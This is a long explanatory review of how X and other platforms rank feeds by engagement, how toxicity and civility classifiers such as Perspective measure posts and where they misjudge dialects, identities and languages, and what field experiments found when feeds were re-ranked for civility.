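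An invented example shows what the ratio does to one user's feed. She is fond of her local library. A friend posts a photo of its reading room, and she has a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.2% chance of replying. A stranger posts that libraries waste public money. She would never like that post, but there is a 1% chance that she will reply to object. With the revised 2023 weights, counting only likes and replies, the scores are:

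- friend's photo: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077
- stranger's complaint: 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135

The complaint scores much higher than the photo, even though she is ten times as likely to like the photo as to reply to the complaint. With the August 2026 weights, the photo ranks higher, scoring 0.060 to the complaint's 0.050. But if she argues with a few such complaints and the model raises its estimate of the chance she will reply from 1% to 1.5%, the complaint scores 0.075 and ranks above the photo again.

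### Users' values and the feed's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this process on X. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which shows posts from accounts they chose to follow, and their ranked For You feed. Participants also reported their own values on a scale from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes 19 values, including tradition, caring and hedonism.

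The team then used a language model they had trained on human judgements to label the values expressed in each post. They used the labels to estimate which values made a post by a followed account more likely to appear in For You, an effect they called amplification. The feed amplified posts expressing what Schwartz calls conservation, meaning tradition, conformity and security (a coefficient of 0.133), and, less strongly, openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts that expressed concern for others or for nature (−0.054) and posts about power and personal success (−0.036).

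Epstein and colleagues used rank correlations to compare these patterns with what people said they cared about. For each person, they ranked the 19 values by importance to that person and by amplification, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. They then averaged these scores across people. A score of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly reversed rankings, and 0 means no relation.

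People's values agreed moderately well with the posts of the accounts they followed, at 0.30, and this didn't differ by party. Their agreement with what the feed amplified was negative, at −0.15. The researchers ran the same comparison for each kind of engagement:

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
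| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the feed amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Participants had noticed some of the mismatch, but both Democrats and Republicans underestimated it. Democrats thought the feed was less in line with their values than Republicans did. A preregistered replication again found a negative figure for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so X's feed may not have been misaligned for Republicans.

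Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement events but could still have a large influence on the ranking. If the predictions match what people do and the revised 2023 weights still applied in 2024, which nobody outside X can confirm, replies would supply between half and two thirds of all the points from likes, reposts and replies. The exact share depends on how the other 93.2% of events divides between likes and reposts.

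### How much of the mismatch replies explain

Epstein and colleagues propose a "flywheel", in which Democrats see many posts that offend their values, reply to them, and are therefore shown more. The pattern in the table fits this idea, but the direct evidence is thin. The analysis of personal engagement covers 961 events from 149 people over 24 hours. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies are based on about 65 events. The paper calls for a causal test with more data, and Epstein described the study as observational in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

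The correlations for replies are also close to zero. This suggests that a reply carries almost no information about whether the user shares a post's values, not that people reply mainly to what they oppose. Giving replies 27 times the weight of likes is therefore a poor way to learn what someone cares about, but it can't easily explain the whole mismatch. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all agreed at least slightly with their values, while the feed's amplification didn't. For Democrats, too, the amplified posts were further from their values than the posts they replied to.

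Something else probably contributed, possibly the overall pattern of engagement that the paper reports. The posts that drew the most engagement across X mainly expressed values associated with Republicans, so a ranker that learned partly from everybody's behaviour would have favoured those values for everybody. The researchers also appear to have calculated alignment by comparing each person's values with one set of amplification estimates for the whole sample. If so, part of the partisan gap could arise simply because Democrats rate tradition and conformity lower than Republicans do, even if X had not learned what annoys any particular Democrat.

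The study measured the values that posts expressed, and a post in favour of following rules can be polite. Press reports nevertheless described the findings as about "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. The amplification estimates also leave out posts by strangers, which make up part of the For You feed and may well include more deliberate provocation. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account, says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper doesn't show this. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, and likes and reposts were far more common than replies.

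Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, provided stronger support for the reply mechanism. On 18 August 2026, the day after the paper appeared, he wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", and said the company had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same. Bier could see internal data that Epstein and colleagues couldn't, and he had little reason to invent a fault in his own product. He was less impartial about the remedy, which he had announced himself.

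### X's boost for friends' posts

In July 2026, while Bier still ran the product, X began giving more prominence to posts among "mutuals", people who follow each other. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported the change as a way to make friends' replies more visible. In an August post, Bier described it as a correction to the reply predictor. He wrote that X had given predicted replies "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

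The published weights don't quite match that description. According to Foreground Digital, X adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 when the two people follow each other, which makes the total 20, or four times the ordinary weight. Bier may have confused adding 15 with multiplying by 15, or X may have changed the setting between July and the August release. He also said the algorithm no longer favoured replies, but the August weights still counted a reply to a stranger's post as much as ten likes.

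In the library example, the bonus raises the friend's photo from 0.060 to 0.090 and leaves the stranger's complaint at 0.050. The photo now stays ahead until the chance of an angry reply passes 1.8%. For someone with many active friends on X, the bonus could move many provocative posts down the feed. It doesn't help a user whose friends rarely post, because the complaint keeps its points and has few posts to compete with. The bonus also raises friends' posts that start arguments, since an angry reply to a friend earns the same 20 points as a kind one.

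Nobody appears to have checked the claimed tenfold reduction. Bier didn't define ragebait or say how X had counted it, and neither 404 Media nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports an independent test. The Engadget writer says their own feed suggests the claim is wrong, but that is only one feed. When X first announced the change, Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* pointed out that the company had described the result it wanted without demonstrating it. The published code isn't enough to verify the reduction, because the number of hostile posts people see also depends on the prediction models and on what others write. A convincing check would require collecting feeds again, as Epstein and colleagues did in 2024, and rating the posts for hostility.

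X may since have gone further. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, in which an X user called Mick used AI to read a later release of the code, reports a label for posts that fish for replies. The label removes all the points for predicted replies, though Mick couldn't confirm that the penalty was active. The same release reportedly contains an unused rule, called "negativity" by X, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many link clicks. If Mick has read the code correctly, X has considered guessing a post's tone from the pattern of reactions to it. Such a rule could also penalize posts that aren't hostile, since a moving appeal for a missing child would probably draw a high share of reposts too.

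### What people did when toxic posts disappeared

Changing the reply weight helps only if hostile posts benefit mainly from replies. An experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, reported in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), suggests that they don't. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), written by one of the researchers, the team asked 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube to install a browser extension that tracked their behaviour. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic (rude, disrespectful or hostile) posts and comments from a randomly chosen group.

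The researchers compared how each group's behaviour changed after the hiding began. People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the three platforms, looked at less content and saw fewer advertisements. Time spent on Facebook fell by about 10% (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025, *Essays on Economics of Media*). Some of the lost activity moved to other social media sites where the extension hid nothing.

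Users were randomly assigned the cleaner feed, so this is causal evidence, unlike the comparisons of values on X. It also covers time spent and advertising, so a platform that gave replies no weight could still gain from showing toxic posts. Replacing replies with time spent as the target, as YouTube did with clicks, wouldn't remove the reward for abuse. If only one platform reduced toxic posts, its users might also move to a rival, at least for part of the day.

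However, hiding a toxic post removes more than its toxicity, and the gaps alone may make a comment thread duller. A separate survey experiment helps address this problem because it varied the toxicity of posts directly. It found that toxic content made people curious, and that curiosity raised engagement.

The same survey experiment also tested whether seeing such posts made people better off. It measured their clicks and how much they wanted to be paid to transcribe 100 social media posts. People who find the posts unpleasant should ask for more, even if they were eager to look at them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev concludes that toxicity can raise engagement while lowering welfare, which would make time spent a hackable proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

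That conclusion is less secure than the result about time. The dissertation's summary also calls the welfare responses "mixed". An earlier abstract of *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* said only that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned", and the May 2026 revision doesn't mention welfare. The conclusion also doesn't imply that people feel better once the insults are gone, since later work on hiding toxic content has found some harm to users' mental health.

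In the field experiment, users who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. Promoting a hostile post may therefore lead to more hostile replies, which other users then see and answer. Removing hostile posts from feeds could also prevent others from being written, though the experiment was too small to show what would happen if this were done for every user.

### Opinions and dislike of the other side

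Hostile posts can hold people's attention without changing their minds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment that switched users between X's ranked and chronological feeds. The ranking changed some political opinions but had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

The effect on opinions contrasts with the results of the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, but hostile posts may not have caused it. Epstein and colleagues cite the experiment among studies that found X amplifying conservative content, and a feed can influence opinion through the subjects and arguments it shows people, even when they are expressed politely. Switching feeds changes the whole ranking at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of angry posts from the effect of a different political mix.

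The lack of a measured effect on affective polarization is harder to interpret. Years of political conflict may have fixed people's feelings about the other party so firmly that one change to a feed makes little difference. As Clementson's argument implies, the chronological feed may also have contained posts written to do well in the ranked one. Or there may have been an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

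Milli and colleagues, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that the political tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Together with the toxicity experiment and Bier's admission, this makes a good case that engagement ranking shows people more hostility than they would otherwise see. There is no comparable case that the extra hostility makes them dislike their opponents more. Using a civility score could therefore rid a feed of insults without changing scores on the feeling thermometer, the usual survey measure of warmth towards each party. That would be a failure if the platform adopted the civility score to reduce partisan dislike, but not if it did so to reduce abuse.

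## How civility is measured and where the measures err

For most of the past decade, researchers and publishers have used Perspective, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, to judge the tone of posts and comments automatically. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 research papers that use or study it.

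### How raters' opinions become a number

When its comment tool launched, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one "likely to make you leave a discussion", according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Raters placed comments on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy", according to an early version of Jigsaw's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*. In the current version, Jigsaw defines toxic comments as likely to make "someone" leave, so people have to guess at others' reactions, whereas they can apply the earlier definition using their own.

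The software learns from the share of raters who object to each comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if seven raters out of ten call a comment toxic, a model might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic. On this reading, a score of 0.7 for "Only a fool would cycle on that road" means about seven readers in ten would object. The score doesn't measure how bad the comment is, so a remark that nearly everyone finds slightly rude can score higher than one that half its readers find frightening.

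Hartmann and colleagues doubt that the scores support even this reading. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. Jigsaw's documentation also describes adjusting the scores to a collection in which half the comments are toxic, a proportion found on hardly any real site.

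Suppose that 5% of a site's comments are toxic, and that the scores would be accurate probabilities if half of them were. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a comment scoring 0.7 is toxic is then

(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 0.11.

Only about one in nine comments with that score would be toxic, and about one in three of those scoring 0.9.

A site that deletes toxic comments also has to choose a threshold. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, a commenting add-on, rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. Researchers have often used 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues complain that many don't report their threshold. A feed ranker can avoid using a threshold by subtracting the toxicity score from a post's ranking score. But then a post that scores 0.3 for toxicity instead of 0.1 can rank lower, even though neither score would get a comment deleted.

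Perspective also does badly at tasks that sound similar to its own. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gervais and colleagues that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of Congress. At the best possible threshold, Perspective reached an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil posts that are flagged, so a classifier that gets a third on both has an F1 of 0.33.

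### Scores for curiosity, compassion and reasoning

A ranker that only avoids toxicity won't necessarily find good conversation, because even a bus timetable has a very low toxicity score. Jigsaw later added experimental scores for "bridging attributes", qualities that might help people talk across a divide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw adapted PaLM 2, a Google language model, by training it on human ratings of comments from Reddit, Wikipedia, The New York Times and other news sites.

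Some of those ratings come from *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024), in which seven American raters labelled 11,973 comments that readers left on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Crowd workers usually label alone, but these raters trained together, argued over the definitions and met every week to discuss hard cases.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance. The last column gives the AUC from Stray and colleagues, which is the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen comment with the attribute higher than a randomly chosen comment without it.

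| Attribute | What the comment does | Alpha, crowd workers | Alpha, trained group | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Makes specific or well-argued points without disrespect | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Curiosity | Asks questions to understand a person or idea better | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Compassion | Shows concern or support for other people's feelings | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Respect | Shows appreciation, or grants that someone has a point | no figure | 0.49 | 0.96 |
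| Alienation | Portrays someone as inferior or as not belonging | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Moral outrage | Directs anger or disgust at people who seem to violate the author's values | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

Discussion seems to have helped a good deal, though the two groups labelled different comments, which may account for some of the improvement. Even the trained group's agreement is below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff suggested for tentative conclusions.

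The AUC figures, which look much better, measure how well the software reproduces the raters' labels. If the raters share a blind spot, the software can learn it and still get a high AUC. The measure is meant to help people talk across political divides, but none of these raters placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, and one admitted finding it very hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics.

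Stray and colleagues built a ranker that combines these attributes with the older toxicity scores. A post's score is

bridging − ½ · persuasion − ½ · toxicity.

Bridging is the average of the scores for reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, personal stories and affinity (references to shared interests or outlooks). Toxicity is the average of the scores for toxicity, insult, identity attack and threat. Persuasion is the average of fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, which the researchers averaged together because their scores rose and fell together. As a result, a full point of alienation lowers a post's score by only 1/18, while a full point of curiosity raises it by 1/6.

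### Ratings of partisan animosity

Large language models can rate posts against a written description, without thousands of labelled examples. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took eight measures that political scientists had used in surveys and rewrote them as instructions for GPT-4:

- partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party's supporters
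- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- social distrust
- social distance, or not wanting to mix with the other side
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

The model rates how far a post promotes each attitude, and the researchers add up the eight ratings. Human coders using the same scheme reached an alpha of 0.895, far higher than for the bridging attributes. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human coders' ratings.

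*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a yes-or-no label for posts on X. The software first picks out political posts. A language model then counts how many of the eight attitudes each one expresses, and a post qualifies if it expresses at least four. In the study's feeds from the summer of 2024, 32% of posts were political and a third of those qualified, or about one post in ten overall.

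That is a lot of posts to express four separate antidemocratic or hostile attitudes each. American politics was very hostile that summer, but the attitudes also overlap. "Never trust a word those people say, and never work with them" could count as animosity, distrust, distance and opposition to cooperation. Applying survey measures to posts is also difficult because a survey asks people about their own attitudes, whereas a post may quote an attitude to condemn it. GPT-4's close match with human coders suggests that it can do their job, but only an experiment can show whether posts with high ratings make readers dislike their opponents.

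### Perspective closes at the end of 2026

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting requests for access in February. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it won't help users move to another service. The bridging attributes run on the same service, so anyone ranking by them needs a replacement too. The comments that Schmer-Galunder and colleagues labelled are public, though, so others can train new software on them.

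One alternative, Detoxify, is free to download and was trained on data that Jigsaw published, so it reproduces much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, also free to download, apply a policy that the operator writes. Some forum operators have already switched to general language models. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread about the forum software Discourse, a contributor recommends this switch because each community can set its own rules.

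Scores are harder to compare when sites can give the same model different instructions. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both comes with a clear statement of what it measures and lets users keep a fixed version. They have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that later tools can be matched to them.

Perspective shows why a fixed version matters. Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of test sentences, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. A feed that ranks by such a score could change suddenly without anyone at the platform changing the ranking formula.

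### Disagreement about what is rude

When Perspective gave content a 90% chance of being toxic, only half of the participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* agreed. Instagram's classifier, by contrast, flagged only 27% of the comments that most participants called toxic.

In the same study, setting the threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and setting it for each person improved accuracy by 86%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be between individuals, including people of the same age or background. But Jigsaw reports that raters' identities made a statistically significant difference to how they judged comments about identity.

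Personal thresholds suit a tool that hides comments from readers who would rather not see them. They are less suitable if the platform wants to reduce hostility overall, because the people most willing to read abuse would still see it.

### Higher scores for some groups

In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. The usual explanation is that words such as "gay" often appeared in abusive comments in the training data, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to reduce it. Even after that, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* found that a sentence beginning "As a Black woman" and agreeing with the previous comment scored 32% for toxicity, while the same sentence beginning "As a French man" scored 3%.

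A site with a deletion threshold of 0.8 would have kept both comments, but the difference in their toxicity scores would still affect their ranking. With the weights of Stray and colleagues, a toxicity score 0.29 higher lowers a post's ranking score by 0.036. To offset this, the Black woman's comment would need to score about 0.22 higher than the Frenchman's on curiosity or another bridging attribute.

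Dialect causes a similar error. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets by African Americans were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labeled offensive by classifiers trained on popular research datasets. The error came partly from the human labels used in training, since raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

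Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review finds that Perspective still over-flags African American English, posts about LGBTQ life and slurs that a group has reclaimed. It also still misses hatred aimed at minorities, and a 2025 audit found that it missed much of it. The current size of the dialect gap is less certain, because Sap's figure describes other classifiers and Jigsaw has changed its model since. Outsiders can't trace the cause either, because Jigsaw hasn't published who its raters were.

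Scores also differ widely between languages. One study found that an abusive word in Hindi scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A 2025 study found that Perspective rated German texts as more toxic than comparable texts in other languages. A platform that applied one formula worldwide would unfairly demote German posts and miss abuse in Hindi.

### Missing context and disguised abuse

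Perspective scores each text on its own, so "You absolute idiot" gets the same toxicity score whether the writer is teasing a friend or abusing a stranger. A comment that quotes an insult to object to it can also get a high score.

In 2020 John Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested how much context matters by asking people to rate comments with and without the preceding message. In one experiment, about 5% of comments got the opposite label when raters could see that message. The share is small, but these may well be the comments in heated arguments, where a civility score matters most. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' raters also saw comments without the surrounding conversation, so the bridging attributes have the same weakness.

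Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to take account of who is speaking, to whom, and what came before. Such a tool would misjudge teasing and quotation less often, but its operator would have to collect more personal data.

People can also disguise abuse, and misspelling an insult used to be an easy way to lower its score. *A New Generation of Perspective API* describes a later Jigsaw model that works from characters instead of a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelt insult still resembles the original. The model did better than the comparison models in tests that included disguised spelling and emoji-based hate.

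Coded language is harder to detect because an ordinary word that a group has adopted as a slur looks the same as it does in ordinary use. Perspective systematically misses hatred that readers can recognise only with background knowledge. Retraining helps until people choose new words. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a post, so abuse after that point didn't affect the score.

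### Twitter's search for a measure of healthy conversation

Twitter once hoped to measure more than tone. In March 2018 Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, said the company would work to improve the health of public conversation, and asked outside researchers how to measure it. One starting point came from Cortico, a non-profit with ties to the MIT Media Lab, which had suggested measuring whether people pay attention to the same subjects, accept the same facts, meet a variety of opinions and are open to them.

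More than 230 groups sent proposals, and in July Twitter chose two. A team at Oxford planned to study whether contact with people from different backgrounds reduces prejudice online. The other team, led by Rebekah Tromble of Leiden University, planned to measure how much people with different views talk to each other, and to separate rude posts from intolerant ones. Negotiations over access to users' data delayed the work, and Twitter never published a health score that outsiders could check.

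In May 2018, Twitter began using account behavior to rank replies, demoting those from people who, for example, had opened several accounts at once or kept tweeting at strangers who didn't follow them. Twitter reported that abuse reports from conversations fell by 8% in early tests. These signals don't depend on dialect or vocabulary, but they don't catch vile posts from accounts that otherwise behave well.

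### Rude posts and intolerant ones

Tromble's team included Patrícia Rossini, a communication researcher whose work builds on a distinction that Zizi Papacharissi drew in 2004. Papacharissi used "impoliteness" for bad manners and "incivility" for messages that threaten democracy, deny people their freedoms or stereotype social groups. Rossini calls rudeness "incivility" and attacks on people's rights or dignity "intolerance". Despite the different terms, both hold that people can be rude without harming democracy and can harm it while being polite.

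Consider two invented posts:

- "Anyone who thinks Muslims shouldn't be allowed to vote is a bloody idiot."
- "I respect everyone's views here, but I don't think Muslims should be allowed to vote. What do others think?"

A toxicity classifier would probably give the first post the higher score, because it contains an insult and a swear word. The second could score points for respect and curiosity. It might also score highly on alienation, since it excludes people from public life. But under Stray and colleagues' weights, a curiosity score of one third cancels the largest possible penalty for alienation. The penalty for an identity attack is larger, up to 1/8, but it applies only if the classifier recognises a courteous sentence as an attack.

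A language model using the eight-part scheme should classify the second post as support for an undemocratic practice, but under Piccardi and colleagues' rule, the post would count only if it also expressed at least three of the other seven attitudes. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, by Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, covers condescension, dismissiveness and unfair generalisation as well as open hostility. Its scheme would catch more polite contempt, but it could still miss the second post, which is harmful because of what it proposes and need not be condescending.

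Critics of civility argue that such mistakes consistently favour people who are already comfortable. The political theorist Iris Marion Young objected that rules of calm debate give an advantage to people whose education taught them to speak that way, and make others' anger look like a lack of reasons. Someone whose brother has just been wrongfully arrested is unlikely to write about it with curiosity. The moral outrage score covers anger at anyone who seems to violate the author's values, whether or not the anger is justified. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues include a complaint about plagiarism among their examples.

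In a 2021 study, Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues found that Perspective rated many drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts, largely because the drag queens used mock insults and reclaimed slurs among friends. In a study of Brazilian political comments, Rossini found that rude comments often included reasons and appeared where people disagreed, whereas intolerance was more common where people already agreed with each other. A ranker that demotes rudeness may therefore demote some of the arguments between opponents that a democracy needs.

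Hostility can silence people too. Jigsaw argues that toxic speech and harassment make people less likely to take part online, and that marginalised groups suffer most. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 27% of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing others harassed, and 13% had stopped using a service. Comment studies like Rossini's can't count these people, because someone who stays silent leaves no comment to analyse. The finding that toxic posts raise the average time spent on a platform doesn't rule out this silencing, since some users may leave while others stay longer to argue.

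The survey was about harassment, though, and most rude posts aren't harassment. A ranker could protect people from being driven out by heavily demoting threats and repeated personal abuse, without demoting posts that swear about a policy. Adding a heavy penalty for intolerance would also put the two posts about voting in a better order. But then the platform would have to decide which claims deny people their rights, including in disputes over abortion or immigration, where each side accuses the other of denying rights. A tone score probably appeals to the company partly because it lets the company avoid that decision.

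## What happened when feeds were re-ranked for civility

Researchers can change what people see on Facebook or X without the company's help by giving volunteers a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts. Three field experiments in 2024 and 2025 used this method to reduce hostility in people's feeds. Partisan dislike fell slightly in two of them, but in the third, people who no longer saw toxic posts became more anxious and depressed than people who still did.

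### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published it in *Science* in 2025. About 1,200 users took part for ten days. The software moved posts expressing at least four of eight hostile attitudes down the feed for some participants and up for others. Control groups saw posts in X's own order.

People who saw fewer of the hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree feeling thermometer, and people who saw more felt about 2 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference in these effects between Democrats and Republicans. Seeing more of the posts also made people angrier and sadder at the time. The rates at which participants liked and reposted what they saw didn't change significantly.

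The result is more convincing because it works in both directions. Moving hostile posts up did not make people warmer, as it should have if any change to a feed had that effect, perhaps by making X duller. The result also shows that posts with high scores on the eight-part rating affect how readers feel about their opponents, which is evidence the rating had lacked. Gauthier and colleagues had found no such effect from switching whole feeds, but Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of the posts most likely to affect those feelings.

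Ten days is a short time, though. People may answer a thermometer question differently just after using a calmer feed, then drift back to their earlier answers. A platform considering a permanent change would want to know how much of the effect remains after several months.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a longer and much larger experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five rankers. They chose two themselves, both built on Perspective's scores, and selected the other three through a competition among researchers.

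The team screened over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000, mostly on recruitment. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but many soon removed it, so the results cover the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. The software randomly assigned two sevenths of those who enrolled to a control group and one seventh to each ranker.

When a participant opened a feed, the extension collected the first posts, usually about 50, and sent their text to the researchers' server, which returned a new list half a second later. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them in their original order, so that a slower feed couldn't explain any difference between the groups.

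The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations. Affective polarization here combines the feeling thermometer with a question about how comfortable people are having friends in each party. A negative number in the last column means people reported worse experiences on the platforms, and an asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
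| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with high scores on Jigsaw's bridging attributes, such as curiosity and compassion | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also lowered posts and comments for toxicity, moral outrage, alienation and similar qualities | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as a conservative supporting a Democrat | −0.020 | −0.064* |
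| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and Democrats both to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable outlets of differing politics, up to 15% of a user's posts | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Polarization fell under every ranker, though only two of the five results were individually significant. The team had planned in advance to pool all five, which gave a fall of 0.027 standard deviations.

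On the thermometer, participants rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other one, and the rankers narrowed that gap by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, and suggest that results in this field may be replicating. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the 1.5-degree change is significant only at the 10% level and the two studies measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues reported warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap, which also narrows if people cool towards their own party. Participants in the Challenge warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own by similar amounts, and neither change was significant on its own.

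X may also account for much of the effect. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the rankers started, the estimated reduction in polarization fell from 0.027 to 0.015 and was no longer significant. The smaller sample partly explains the loss of significance, but not the smaller estimate.

The team named ten primary outcomes in advance. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment, but not a strong objection to the polarization result, since four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarization.

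The pooled rankers had no significant effect on most other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how far the other side supports violence. Add News didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones, even though it put reliable news in their feeds for months. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to correct exaggerated ideas about opponents, but if anything its users came to think the other party slightly more supportive of violence, though that result isn't significant at the 5% level. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

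Participants also reported worse experiences on the platforms. They answered questions about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The decline was small, at 0.038 standard deviations, but the statistical evidence for it is stronger than for the fall in polarization. It came mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that reading more about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and acknowledges that the team never tested the rankers on users beforehand. Both rankers also added posts from accounts that people didn't follow, and Challenging Stereotypes removed existing posts to make room. People who open Facebook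 to see what their friends think of the election may not want a balanced selection of posts from strangers.

The experiment lasted nearly six months, but people given a new feed had used it for only three to four months by the final survey in mid-January. The two Perspective rankers started on 6 September and the other three in October. Stray and colleagues think three to four months is long enough for people to get used to a new ranking. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but people in the treated groups were no more likely to drop out than people in the control group.

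### Raising civil posts without lowering toxic ones

The two Perspective rankers test a civility score most directly. Ranking posts higher for curiosity, compassion and similar qualities reduced polarization by 0.015 standard deviations, which isn't significant. When the ranker also ranked posts lower for toxicity and outrage, polarization fell by 0.042 standard deviations, which is significant. *Upranking Civility*, an entry in the non-profit Prosocial Design Network's library of design ideas, describes the evidence for raising civil posts alone as "limited to a single null result" and suggests that platforms may need to lower hostile posts as well.

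A plausible reason is that a ranker that scores posts only on civil qualities ranks both a threat and a weather report low, because neither shows curiosity or compassion. Subtracting toxicity puts the threat below the weather report. Both rankers lowered some posts, since every post that rises in a fixed list pushes others down. Each moved posts by about 30% of the list's length on average, or 15 places in a list of 50, so they disturbed the feed by similar amounts.

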